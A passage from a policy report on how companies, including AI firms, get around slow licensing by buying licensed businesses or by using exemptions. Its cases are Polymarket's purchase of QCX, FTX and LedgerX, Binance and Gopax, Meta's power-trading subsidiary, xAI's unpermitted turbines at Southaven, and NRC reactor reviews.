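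The purchase did not let Polymarket open to everyone immediately. Garcia (2025) reported in *Battle for sports betting market heats up* that the company would start with sports betting. According to InGame, the return was much slower than many had expected, and access codes became easy to get only shortly before the college basketball tournament in March 2026. That was about eight months after the purchase, roughly as long as Erebor took to open a new bank.

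Part of this delay came from QCX's license, which did not let brokers handle customers' trades, so each customer had to deal with the exchange directly. Polymarket petitioned on August 14 to remove this limit. The CFTC's *Amended Order of Designation* (2025) removed it 102 days later, after the exchange described new systems for monitoring trades and promised not to start trading through brokers until its data reporting had passed the agency's tests. FMX Futures Exchange, an established exchange, had waited 633 days for the same permission, from April 2022 to January 2024.

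A purchased license also covers only the company that holds it. When Polymarket later wanted its own broker, its affiliate PM Derivatives had to apply for that status. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Says NFA Approved PM Derivatives as FCM* (2026) reports that the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, had approved the application by November 2026, but Reuters reported that the affiliate still needed the CFTC's approval.

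### Companies that applied for themselves

The CFTC has 180 days to decide on an exchange application, under the regulation reproduced in LegalFix's *Procedures for designation*. It can pause that period when an application is incomplete, as it did with EOX Exchange in 2013. QCX's three-year wait was long but not unique, since a version of the CFTC's list of exchanges, *Designated Contract Markets (DCM)*, from between March and July 2025 still shows applications from 2015 and 2016 as pending.

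Gemini, the crypto company of Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, received its exchange license on December 10, 2025. Gemini (2025) called this the end of a five-year process that began with an application on March 10, 2020. But the CFTC's list, updated after March 19, 2025, still showed the application as withdrawn on February 15, 2023. If the list was accurate, Gemini revived its application after that update and got the license in less than nine months.

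This changes the estimate of how much time Polymarket saved. If Polymarket had applied when the investigations ended in July 2025 and waited the longest that Gemini's revived application could have taken, it would have had a license by about April 2026. It processed trades in October 2025, so the purchase may have saved only about six months. If its application had taken as long as QCX's, the purchase would have saved almost three years. Before July 2025, buying a licensed company may have been Polymarket's only realistic way to get a license, because the CFTC was unlikely to license a company it was investigating.

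Gemini's license did not make it fully independent either. O'Boyle (2026) reports that Gemini used QC Clearing, which Polymarket already owned, until the CFTC approved Gemini's own clearinghouse in late April 2026. Gemini therefore depended on a competitor for an essential service for more than four months.

### Whether Polymarket had help

QCX's application had shown no visible progress for three years before the CFTC approved it in the same month that the investigations closed. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the timing was no coincidence. Its *Objection to Polymarket's Acquisition of QCX* (2025), a letter sent three days after the announcement, argued that Polymarket appeared to have picked out QCX in advance and pushed for its approval behind the scenes.

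The letter contains no direct evidence of pressure, and the dates have another possible explanation. The CFTC was approving other applications that had waited for years. Around the same time, it licensed Railbird, a small exchange that had applied in January 2023, and the betting company DraftKings bought Railbird that October. When a regulator clears its backlog, several companies get licenses at once, and large companies that want to enter the market will naturally look among them for one to buy.

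Political connections are easier to document than their effect on approvals. Donald Trump Jr. invests in Polymarket through his venture capital firm, 1789 Capital. The Winklevoss twins are prominent Trump donors. *Winklevoss Twins' Gemini Wins CFTC Approval, Plans Prediction Market Launch 'Soon'* (O'Boyle, 2025) reports that they also appear to have helped sink the nomination of Brian Quintenz, a director of the rival exchange Kalshi, as CFTC chairman. Caroline Pham stayed on as acting chairman, and the agency approved Gemini under her. As with Erebor, a general change of policy could have led to the same approvals without any favor to a particular company.

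The public had little information with which to judge the approval. The CFTC's entry for the QCX application lists six documents, but not the exhibits that name an applicant's owners and directors. Better Markets requested the agency's records on the approval under the federal freedom of information law (*FOIA Request to CFTC re QCX Designation*, 2025).

### Notice and approval

The purchase was possible because the CFTC does not have to approve the buyer of a futures exchange. According to a CFTC proposal published in March 2024, the existing rule requires an exchange to notify the agency of any transaction that transfers 10 percent or more of its equity, at the latest 10 business days after the deal becomes firm. CFTC staff then examine whether the change could harm the exchange's ability to obey the law. They can ask the exchange to show that it complies, but the rule does not let them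 block the sale.

The notice rule also has gaps. A shareholder who goes from 45 to 51 percent gains control of the exchange, but nobody has to report it because the transfer is only 6 percent. The rule doesn't cover a change of ownership at the exchange's parent company either, such as Polymarket's purchase of QCEX's holding company (Polymarket, 2025).

QC Clearing was subject to a stricter rule. Since 2023 a clearinghouse has had to report a change of control at its parent as well, normally three months ahead unless it could not have known by then. QCX's application was still pending on April 21, three months before July 21, so if QC Clearing gave the usual notice, CFTC officials knew who the buyer was before they licensed the exchange. If it relied on the exception, the deal must have been made quickly. The date of the notice would be a better test of Better Markets' suspicion than the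 dates of the public announcements.

Rules for other financial businesses vary a good deal.

| Business | What triggers the rule | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Futures exchange | Transfer of 10 percent of its equity | Notice within 10 business days of a firm deal |
| Platform for trading swaps | Transfer of 50 percent of its equity | The same notice, then a certificate of compliance within two business days of the transfer |
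| Derivatives clearinghouse | A 10 percent change of ownership or a change of control, including through a parent | Notice, normally three months ahead |
| Broker | One owner reaching 25 percent | Application to FINRA at least 30 days ahead, and FINRA's approval |

eCFR's *Information relating to swap execution facility compliance* (2026) contains the rule for swap platforms. FINRA applies much the same standards to a broker's buyer as to a new applicant. The buyer may complete the purchase before FINRA decides, but FINRA can restrict the broker's business in the meantime. This shortens the buyer's wait without giving up the review. Stock exchanges are harder to buy, because their rules commonly cap any one owner's stake and votes, and the SEC must approve changes to those rules. Bank regulators can also stop a buyer before the sale.

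An applicant for an exchange license has to disclose far more than a buyer does. It must name everyone who owns 10 percent or more of it or can otherwise direct its management. It must also describe its directors' and owners' convictions in the past 10 years, disciplinary actions against them in the past five, and any material lawsuits involving it or its affiliates. The CFTC's application form, *Form DCM*, warns that deliberate misstatements may be federal crimes.

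In Polymarket's case, the CFTC already knew the most important facts, because it had brought the 2022 case and conducted one of the investigations itself. A full application would have required officials to decide, in a formal order, whether a company with this record could run an exchange, and critics could have held them to their conclusion. The only license decision they made before the sale was about QCX under its earlier owners. The amended order in November did find that the exchange could comply with the law, but by then Polymarket had owned it for four months.

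The 2024 proposal would have closed part of the gap by extending the notice rule to parent companies and requiring three months' advance notice, with an ownership chart and the sale documents. Exchanges would also have had to set fitness standards for anyone who owned at least 10 percent and could direct their management. The CFTC still could not have vetoed a sale, but it could have asked questions before the new owner took over.

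The CFTC under Pham withdrew the proposal on September 15, 2025, 56 days after Polymarket's announcement. In *Requirements for Designated Contract Markets and Swap Execution Facilities* (2025), the agency explained that the industry had changed and that many exchanges belonged to larger companies with their own governance standards. The 2024 proposal had treated ownership by a larger group as a reason for closer attention, because a parent company can cut an exchange's compliance staff or influence how it applies its rules. The withdrawal notice does not address that concern.

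The CFTC returned to a related problem in August 2026 with *Conflicts and Affiliations*, a proposal that covers conflicts of interest at exchanges and clearinghouses and would make brokers disclose their ties to any they are affiliated with.

### FTX's licensed companies

FTX's American company agreed in August 2021 to buy the parent of LedgerX, a small crypto derivatives business in New York, and completed the purchase about two months later. The CFTC had already registered LedgerX as a swap platform and clearinghouse in July 2017 and as a futures exchange in June 2019 (CFTC 2019). The purchase therefore gave FTX three licenses that LedgerX had taken years to obtain.

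The licenses let FTX offer crypto options and futures to Americans legally, but only if customers deposited enough money to cover their largest possible loss. FTX wanted to let customers trade with borrowed money and to manage the risk with its own software instead of through brokers, and it applied for permission in December 2021. The CFTC asked for public comments and held a discussion in May 2022, where established exchanges and brokers objected. It had not decided when FTX went bankrupt on November 11, 2022. The CFTC had no say over who bought LedgerX, but it could withhold permission for a riskier business.

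None of this exposed the fraud. Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had taken customers' deposits from FTX's main exchange, which operated offshore, and used them at his trading firm, Alameda. CFTC examiners could inspect LedgerX, but they had no authority over the offshore exchange. News reports about Alameda's finances led customers to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

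LedgerX's customers did not lose their money. CFTC rules require a clearinghouse to keep customers' funds separate from its own, so FTX could not treat that money as the company's. LedgerX stayed out of the bankruptcy and kept operating. The owner of the MIAX exchanges bought it in 2023 for about $50 million, and the license passed to a third owner.

Licenses that FTX bought elsewhere had similar effects. In 2022 it bought Liquid, a licensed crypto exchange in Japan, where the law also requires exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own. When FTX began to collapse, the Japanese regulator ordered the exchange to keep its assets in the country, and customers were able to withdraw their money starting in February 2023. In Australia, FTX had bought a company with a financial services license, which the regulator suspended within a week of the bankruptcy.

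An approval rule did apply when FTX's American company bought Embed, which processed trades for other brokers. FINRA's review of new owners did not stop the deal, which closed on September 30, 2022, six weeks before the bankruptcy. This is only one case, and the company that bought Embed was separate on paper from the offshore exchange where the money was missing. But it suggests that an approval rule would not necessarily have stopped FTX from buying LedgerX. Reviewers mostly see the documents that a buyer gives them, and in 2021 FTX looked like a rich and successful company.

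Like FTX, Polymarket combines a licensed American exchange with a larger business abroad. Its executives told the Associated Press that they keep the two apart, and it has hired former Justice Department and FBI officials to supervise trading. Nobody has accused Polymarket of taking customers' money, but the similarity matters because CFTC officials again supervise the American company much more closely than the group that owns it.

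### Gopax: a purchase that stalled

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, agreed in February 2023 to buy a controlling stake in Gopax, one of the few South Korean exchanges licensed to trade crypto for the national currency. Gopax needed a buyer because it could not repay customers of a savings product that depended on Genesis, an American lender that had frozen withdrawals a few months earlier.

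South Korean law at the time did not require a fitness test for an exchange's shareholders, but the exchange had to report new officers, and the country's Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) could refuse to accept the report. Binance obtained the shares, and Gopax reported a new chief executive who came from Binance. The FIU did not accept the change until October 2025, about 32 months after the agreement.

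American legal action against Binance probably explains much of the delay. The SEC sued it in June 2023. That November the company pleaded guilty to violating American money-laundering and sanctions law and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. The SEC dropped its suit in May 2025, and the FIU accepted the officers five months later. Korean officials had no formal power to judge Binance as an owner, but they could do so through the review of its officers.

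The delay also hurt Gopax's savings customers, who had done nothing wrong. Their rescue depended on Binance, and the longer the review took, the longer some of them went without their money. Refusing a doubtful buyer would have done harm too, as it would have with the troubled Georgia bank that Ghaith Pharaon bought.

### When a purchase saves time

Buying a licensed company saves the most time when the authority cannot refuse the buyer and the license already covers the business the buyer wants. The authority could not refuse Polymarket or FTX. The license Polymarket bought covered most of the business it wanted, but the one FTX bought did not cover its planned business, so FTX waited almost a year for permission that it never received. The FIU could refuse Binance's officers, which in practice let it refuse Binance as a buyer.

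The license must also be in use. The CFTC's list includes exchanges that it classes as dormant because they have stopped trading, and these must be reinstated before they can trade again. Nasdaq's futures exchange became dormant on January 1, 2014, applied for reinstatement in February and got it in November, 288 days after applying. A buyer of a dormant exchange could therefore face a longer wait than Erebor did.

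When a buyer only has to notify the regulator, the regulator reviews the buyer's fitness later and has a harder case to make. The CFTC can refuse a license to an applicant that has not shown it can comply. To take the license away after a sale, the agency has to show that the exchange violated the law or the agency's rules, give the exchange notice and a hearing, and defend the decision in a court of appeals. A new owner who obeys the rules for the first year therefore has little risk of losing the license that year.

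For a company with an AI lead of a few months, this difference could determine whether a license limits it at all. Under the CFTC's rule, it could buy an exchange and start trading within about three months, as Polymarket did, or sooner if it kept the exchange's existing business. It could also buy the exchange before the lead began. The price would hardly matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Segregated accounts would protect the exchange's customers, but the owner could still decide which contracts the exchange offered or which technology it ran on.

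Better Markets wants buyers of exchanges and clearinghouses to go through the same review as new applicants. That would remove most of the advantage of buying, but a three-year wait like QCX's would make exchanges hard to sell and protect those already licensed from richer competitors. FINRA's approach has smaller drawbacks. If the CFTC adopted it, a buyer like Polymarket could still take over within about a month, but officials could keep the exchange from expanding its range of contracts until they decided whether the new owner was fit to run it.

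## Meta, xAI and Minnesota Power: three ways into electricity

A company that runs data centers needs a great deal of electricity, but it can get it without becoming a utility. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. State commissions regulate the utilities that sell to homes and businesses, usually as the only supplier in their area. FERC and the state commissions mainly license sellers, so a company that only uses power can stay outside most of these rules.

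| How a data center gets power | Approval from FERC or a state utility commission | Other likely causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Buying from the local utility | None for the buyer, though some states review large special contracts | Connection to the grid |
| Long contract with a power plant | None for the buyer; the plant's owner normally needs FERC's permission to sell | Construction of the plant |
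| Generating on site for its own use | Generally none | Air permit, supply of turbines and gas |
| Reselling power at wholesale | FERC's permission to sell | None, if the seller already has the power |
| Buying an existing power plant | Usually FERC's approval | Negotiation |
| Buying a utility | FERC's approval and that of the states it serves | Negotiation |

Long contracts are routine for AI companies. *Meta, Apex Clean Energy agree to 144-MW Texas solar PPA* (DiGangi, 2026) describes one that Meta signed in September 2026, which gives it all the renewable energy credits from a 144-megawatt solar project. Companies also buy whole plants. *FERC approves TransAlta, PowerTransitions gas-fired power plant deals* (Howland, 2026) reports that PowerTransitions plans to turn a 1.2-gigawatt plant in New York into an "energy campus." Nuclear plants need a separate federal license regardless of how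 their owners use the power.

### Meta's trading company

On September 16, 2025, Meta's subsidiary Atem Energy asked FERC for market-based rate authority, which lets a seller charge whatever wholesale price for power it can negotiate. Without it, a seller has to justify its rates to FERC, usually by its costs. Bloomberg Law's *Willkie Advises Meta on New Plan to Sell Power Amid AI Explosion* (2025) names three lawyers on the application, including Norman Bay, a former chairman of FERC.

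Meta has signed large power contracts for its data centers and sometimes has more electricity than it needs. Energy Central's *Meta Files with US Regulators to Start Selling Wholesale Power* explains that Meta could resell the surplus when prices peak, or sell power from its own generators and batteries. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already taken the same step.

FERC grants the authority to sellers that cannot push up prices by themselves. According to FERC's *What Do I Include in My Application?*, the applicant must show that it and its affiliates meet the standards for two kinds of market power. The first kind, horizontal market power, comes from controlling too much of the generation in an area. One test for it is whether the seller and its affiliates together have less than 20 percent of the available supply, and another is whether the market could meet peak demand without them. In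 a market with 10,000 megawatts available and peak demand of 9,000, a seller whose group has 1,500 megawatts holds 15 percent of the supply and passes the first test. It fails the second because the other sellers can supply only 8,500 megawatts.

Vertical market power comes from controlling something that competing generators need, such as transmission lines or sites for new plants.

Atem could answer these questions briefly. In the passages the American Public Power Association quotes, it told FERC that it was a newly formed Delaware company that owned no generation, transmission or distribution facilities and had no long-term purchases from outside suppliers that it needed to report. It asked to sell to anyone except an affiliated utility with its own service territory.

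FERC requires applicants to enter their ultimate upstream affiliates in a database, though it does not carry out a fitness review like the OCC's for a bank. These affiliates are the owners at the top of a chain in which each link is a holding of at least 10 percent of the votes. Read literally, the rule makes Mark Zuckerberg, rather than Meta, the ultimate upstream affiliate, because he holds most of Meta's votes even though he owns a much smaller share of the company.

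The wait is short because the Federal Power Act normally requires a seller to give FERC 60 days' notice before a new rate takes effect, and if FERC does nothing in that time, the rate takes effect anyway. FERC can slow the process by asking for more information, since the 60 days usually start again when the applicant replies. PolicyRisk's *FERC Reviews New Solar Energy Rate Filings from Companies* gives Atem's requested start date as November 16, 2025, which was 61 days after it applied. Opponents had until early October to object. On another application, filed on June 18, 2019, the order FERC (2020) posted has a file date of August 16, 59 days later.

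A wait of about two months is close to the shortest gap Raschka measured between open and closed AI models. Almost any company could apply before it had a lead, because the application requires no plant, no customers and little money.

After approval, sellers must report to FERC every quarter, even if they sold nothing, according to FERC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Market-Based Rates*. They must also report changes to the facts FERC relied on, and larger sellers submit a new market power analysis every three years. The quarterly reports are public and list individual sales, so outsiders can learn more about Atem's trading than about Erebor's lending, though the reports don't show how Meta uses the electricity it keeps.

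### Waiting for the grid

A company with permission to trade electricity may still wait years for power to reach its data center. A utility or regional grid operator has to study whether its lines and power plants can serve the new user, and someone may have to build more of both. The wait delays an AI company much as a license requirement does, but the engineers are checking the grid's capacity, not who owns the data center.

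States and utilities have traditionally controlled these connections. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, proposed that FERC take charge of connecting users larger than 20 megawatts to the interstate transmission system. In June 2026 FERC instead ordered the regional grid operators to fix their own rules on large users. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the order stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but left the operators on a "short leash."

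Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC will dictate the solutions if the operators fail to deal with the problems it identified (quoted in Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). *What FERC Concurrences Reveal About Large Load Priorities*, an article by lawyers in Law360, treats the commissioners' separate statements as a guide to what they will accept. Until the new rules are in place, an AI company in a hurry has a strong reason to generate its own power.

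### xAI's turbines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did that twice near Memphis, Tennessee. It is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1. Thermal images showed 33 of them running.

None of the turbines had an air permit. The county health department said that turbines on site for less than 364 days did not need one. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines, and opponents appealed. According to the anonymous timeline *Primary documents*, the county's air pollution board voted six to one that December to dismiss the appeal as moot.

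By then xAI was building a larger plant less than ten miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its Colossus 2 data center. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, later sued over the plant, and its *Complaint* (2026) reproduces emails from the start of the project. On July 25, 2025, an xAI vice president, Brent Mayo, told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the planned turbines. Four days later the department replied that the turbines were exempt from permits. The first three were on site by August 1.

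The state's two reasons were that the turbines were mobile, because they sat on trailers, and temporary, because each would run for less than 12 months (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*). The state set no limit on their number and did not require xAI to report new ones.

Outsiders worked out the number of turbines from emails, aerial photographs and press reports. The reports included *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* from Earthjustice, one of the NAACP's legal representatives, and Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

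| Date | Turbines at Southaven without an air permit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | NAACP |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | NAACP |
| January 3, 2026 | 27 | NAACP |
| May 2026 | 33, then 46 | Earthjustice, Rozier |
| June 2026 | 57 | Route Fifty |
| July 30, 2026 | 69 | Rozier |

The number of turbines more than doubled after the NAACP announced in February 2026 that it would sue. The turbines on site did not all run at once. On October 31, 2025, for example, thermal images showed at least nine of the 18 running.

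### Whether the exemption was valid

Federal law requires a permit before building any plant that could emit at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The NAACP estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. At an average of 63 tons each, about four turbines would have reached the threshold.

The NAACP argued that the exemption did not exist. Mississippi's rules list fifteen exemptions, and none covers temporary equipment. They do exempt mobile sources, but federal standards treat a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even when mounted on a vehicle. According to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, the plaintiffs said each turbine weighed more than 200,000 pounds and was 100 feet long.

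The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed its turbine standards on January 15, 2026. According to its fact sheet (EPA 2026), the new standards create a category for temporary stationary turbines that stay in place for up to 24 months, and exempt portable ones that the agency regulates as nonroad engines, like construction machinery. But EPA has not yet adopted nonroad standards for turbines, and Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* explains that the exemption will not be available until it does. Trinity had also been writing to Mississippi officials about the Southaven turbines.

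*Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026), published in February, includes images of the turbines still running. The state continued to hold that they needed no permit.

On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown ruled against xAI on the main legal question, finding that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved plan (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). xAI had relied on the state's advice, but Brown held that that advice did not bind the court. Her ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law or what it would owe.

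### The permit that came later

xAI did get a permit for the plant it meant to keep. On March 10, 2026, three weeks after a public hearing at which nobody supported it, the state's permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. The permit requires pollution controls and modeling of the emissions. Opponents appealed in April. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*, reports that the board upheld its decision after a hearing on November 9 and 10.

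The permit seems to reduce air pollution. xAI estimated in its application that the 41 turbines would emit more than 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. That is about 1.1 tons per megawatt for the 1.2-gigawatt plant. The NAACP's estimate for the first 27 temporary turbines, 495 megawatts in total, comes to about 3.4 tons per megawatt of nitrogen oxides alone. Because these estimates come from the company and its opponents, the true difference may be smaller.

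The permanent turbines then arrived late because of supply problems. xAI asked to keep its temporary ones longer, and on July 30 the state let 13 of them run past their 12-month limit, three of them by up to five months. The order requires the last temporary turbine to stop by July 14, 2027. SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026) reports the first shutdowns, in August.

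The state counted the 12 months separately for each turbine, so xAI could keep bringing in new ones. If the schedule holds, Southaven will have had turbines without a permit for 712 days under an exemption meant to last 12 months. A wait for a permit cannot shorten a company's AI lead if the company already runs its data center on temporary power. Refusing a permit in July 2025 would only have delayed a data center, but by the time officials considered the extension, refusing it would have meant cutting power to a working one.

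### Penalties and political help

The law allows a penalty of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted the whole plant as one violation, the maximum fine for a year would be about $45 million, or 0.2 percent of the $20 billion that SuperTalk Mississippi gives as the cost of the data center. If the court counted 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, or 6 percent. A company that values its AI lead highly might accept even the larger fine. The NAACP has asked for an order to stop the turbines, which would hurt the company more.

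The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue over missing permits, but on June 15, 2026, the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the NAACP's suit and dismiss it. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, supported dismissal. In October, Judge Brown let the government join but refused to let it end the case alone (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department does have that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

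xAI also tried to pause the case in a federal appeals court. It argued there that the military relies on its chatbot, Grok, for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). If that is accurate, the government had become dependent on a company before anyone had enforced the permit requirement against it. Private plaintiffs kept the issue alive after the state had granted the exemption and the federal government had taken xAI's side.

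Air officials learned little about who controlled the plant, because an air permit concerns emissions. The formal owner was MZX Tech, a Wyoming company that belongs to xAI. That connection was not hidden, since Mayo signed for both companies. The main thing the public didn't know was the number of turbines. In July 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) used regulators' emails to give a count that neighbors could not have got from a public application.

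In May 2026 the EPA proposed letting developers lay foundations, pipes and wiring before they have a major air permit. *EPA Data Center Permits Raise Local Concerns* (Waters, 2026) notes that the proposal was not final in mid-September and that early construction can shift the balance between developers, regulators and residents. In July the EPA (2026) also issued guidance that its acid rain program does not cover power plants with no connection to the public grid. Neither change would have excused the missing permits at Southaven, where xAI ran the turbines as well as installing them.

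### Buying Minnesota Power

Buying a utility takes much longer. On May 6, 2024, ALLETE, the parent company of Minnesota Power, agreed to sell itself for $6.2 billion, including debt. The buyers were Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), an American investment firm, and the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which invests Canadians' pension contributions. Minnesota Power serves about 150,000 customers in the northeast of the state, and mines and paper mills use much of its electricity. The deal closed on December 15, 2025, 588 days after the announcement.

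FERC approved the sale on December 19, 2024. When it reviews a utility merger, it considers the effects on competition, rates and regulators' ability to supervise the company, and whether the utility might subsidize its new owners' other businesses. The law gives it 180 days to decide, which it can extend by up to another 180. ALLETE also owned a small utility in Wisconsin, so Wisconsin had to approve the sale too.

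Minnesota's review took almost 15 months. The Public Utilities Commission had to decide under state law whether the sale was consistent with the public interest, and it sent the case to an administrative law judge, Megan McKenzie. The state's attorney general, the big industrial customers and environmental groups could question the buyers' witnesses and demand internal documents. FERC held no such hearing in its review.

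ALLETE argued that it needed rich private owners to pay for the shift to carbon-free electricity, which Minnesota law requires by 2040. In July 2025 McKenzie recommended rejecting the sale. She found that the company had not shown it could not raise the money on the stock market. She also concluded, from confidential documents that outsiders could not read, that the buyers intended to use their control to earn more than public shareholders would.

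McKenzie examined the buyers more closely than anyone had in the earlier cases. She looked at what they planned to do, while the Federal Reserve had mainly checked whether First American's buyers could afford their shares. But her report was only a recommendation. The state's Department of Commerce, which had opposed the sale, settled with the buyers that month, and on October 3 the five commissioners unanimously approved the sale.

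The buyers' commitments included:

- keeping the headquarters in Duluth;
- leaving the costs of the deal out of customers' bills;
- providing capital for the company's investment plan;
- waiting before asking for another rate increase;
- putting $50 million into clean energy technology.

The commission can easily check most of these promises. A promise of capital is harder to enforce, because the owners and the utility can disagree about how much the utility needs. Minnesota still has more leverage than a bank regulator that relies on an investor's commitment to stay passive, since Minnesota Power cannot raise its rates without opening its accounts to the commission.

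In October 2024, during the state's review, the investment manager BlackRock completed its purchase of GIP. BlackRock's funds already held shares in many American utilities on the condition that they not try to control them, but BlackRock now owned a business that was buying control of a utility.

GIP also invests in AI through a partnership with BlackRock, Microsoft and MGX, the Abu Dhabi firm that used World Liberty's stablecoin. xAI joined the partnership in March 2025. Twelve days after the commission's vote, GIP and its partners announced that they would buy Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion. Minnesota Power has to serve every customer in its territory, so it cannot simply send its electricity to its owners' data centers. The state commission must also approve its contracts with affiliates. But a data center that only rents space to GIP's partners might not count as an affiliate,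 and the utility would still have a reason to connect it first.

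## Three Mile Island and the new reactors: nuclear licenses for data centers

A company can often run gas turbines for its own data center without an energy regulator's permission, but a nuclear reactor needs federal approval no matter who uses the power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors, and its reviews are among the longest any American business faces. Since May 2025, President Trump has pressed the NRC to decide faster. He has also opened a way for the Department of Energy or the Army to authorize reactors instead of the NRC, including reactors for AI data centers on federal land.

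### What the NRC examines

Most of the review concerns safety. In a safety analysis report, the applicant explains how the reactor would behave in normal operation and in accidents, and NRC engineers check the explanation by asking written questions. Under the traditional procedure, a company needs a permit to build the plant and a separate license to run it.

The applicant must also show that it has, or can reasonably expect to raise, enough money to build the plant and buy its first fuel. An owner that cannot recover its costs through regulated rates must show how it would pay for the first five years of operation. Every owner must provide for the cost of dismantling the reactor.

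Bank regulators check directors, senior executives and large shareholders, but the checks at a nuclear plant extend to much more junior workers. Anyone, including a contractor, who wants to enter the protected areas without an escort must pass a background investigation, an FBI criminal records check and a psychological assessment. The plant's operator does most of this checking under NRC rules.

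The ownership test is also strict. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC may not license a company that it knows or has reason to believe is "owned, controlled, or dominated" by foreigners. "Reason to believe" is a low standard of proof. In the First American case, the Federal Reserve Board maintained that it could not refuse the buyers on suspicion, but under a rule like the NRC's, the evidence it had might have been enough to refuse them.

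The rule has stopped at least one project. UniStar, a joint venture, wanted to build a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. In 2010 its American half-owner sold its stake to its partner, the French state-controlled utility EDF. An NRC licensing board ruled in August 2012 that UniStar could not hold a license, although nobody had accused EDF of hiding anything.

Congress relaxed the rule in 2024. The NRC may now license owners from India and from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, if it finds that they pose no threat to security or safety. EDF could qualify, but the United Arab Emirates is not an OECD member, so an Emirati company such as MGX could not take control of a reactor. The 2024 Act sets no percentage for smaller stakes, which leaves them to the NRC's judgment. Applicants report their own ownership and their directors' citizenship, so a nominee willing to lie could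 get past this test much as BCCI's nominees got past the Board.

A company that buys a licensed reactor still has to go through the NRC's review. Nobody may transfer control of a reactor license, "directly or indirectly," without the NRC's written consent, and selling the license holder's parent company counts as a transfer. Polymarket needed no such consent when it bought the holding company of a licensed exchange.

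The public can read most of an application online, except for trade secrets and security details, and people a plant would affect can ask for a hearing. Outsiders therefore learn much more about a reactor than they could about World Liberty's bank.

### How long the NRC takes

| Project | What the NRC had to decide | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | Transfer of the license to a new owner | 355 days, to December 2021 |
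| Palisades, Michigan | Return to operation | About 22 months, to July 2025 |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | Return to operation | Not finished in late September 2026, two years after the owner announced the plan |
| TerraPower, Wyoming | Construction permit | About 23 months, to March 2026 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | Construction permit | 14 months, to 2026 |

Crane is the new name for Unit 1, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Unit 2 partly melted down in March 1979 and never ran again. Unit 1 was down for refueling at the time, and the NRC ordered it to stay shut. It restarted in October 1985 and ran until its owner closed it in 2019. In September 2024 Constellation, the present owner, announced that it would restart Unit 1 and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years. The reactor can produce 835 megawatts, and the Department of Energy has lent $1 billion toward the restart, according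 to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

A reactor's license no longer allows operation once the owner certifies that it has permanently shut the reactor down and removed the fuel. The NRC has no special procedure for reversing this, so Constellation asked for an exemption and three license amendments. Together, these would let Crane run until April 2034, when its old license would have expired. The NRC published a draft environmental finding for comment in June 2026 and the final one in late September, but Constellation still needed the exemption and the amendments. The company expects to restart the reactor in 2027.

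The project also had to get its power onto the grid. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that FERC let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights, close to the amount Crane needs, from a plant in Philadelphia.

Microsoft did not have to apply to the NRC for the restart. The NRC reviews Constellation, and Microsoft is only its customer, as World Liberty was BitGo's. Microsoft still has to wait, because the reactor cannot run until Constellation has its approvals. An AI company that needs electricity sooner can sign a contract for power from a reactor that is already running.

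The sale of the Palisades plant shows how long a buyer can wait for the NRC's consent. Entergy was leaving the nuclear business and agreed to sell the plant to Holtec, which planned to dismantle it. The companies applied for the license transfer in December 2020, and the NRC consented almost a year later. That review alone took longer than any AI lead measured so far. Michigan's attorney general had asked for a hearing on whether Holtec had enough money, but the commissioners granted the request in July 2022, after the sale had closed, so it did not delay the buyer.

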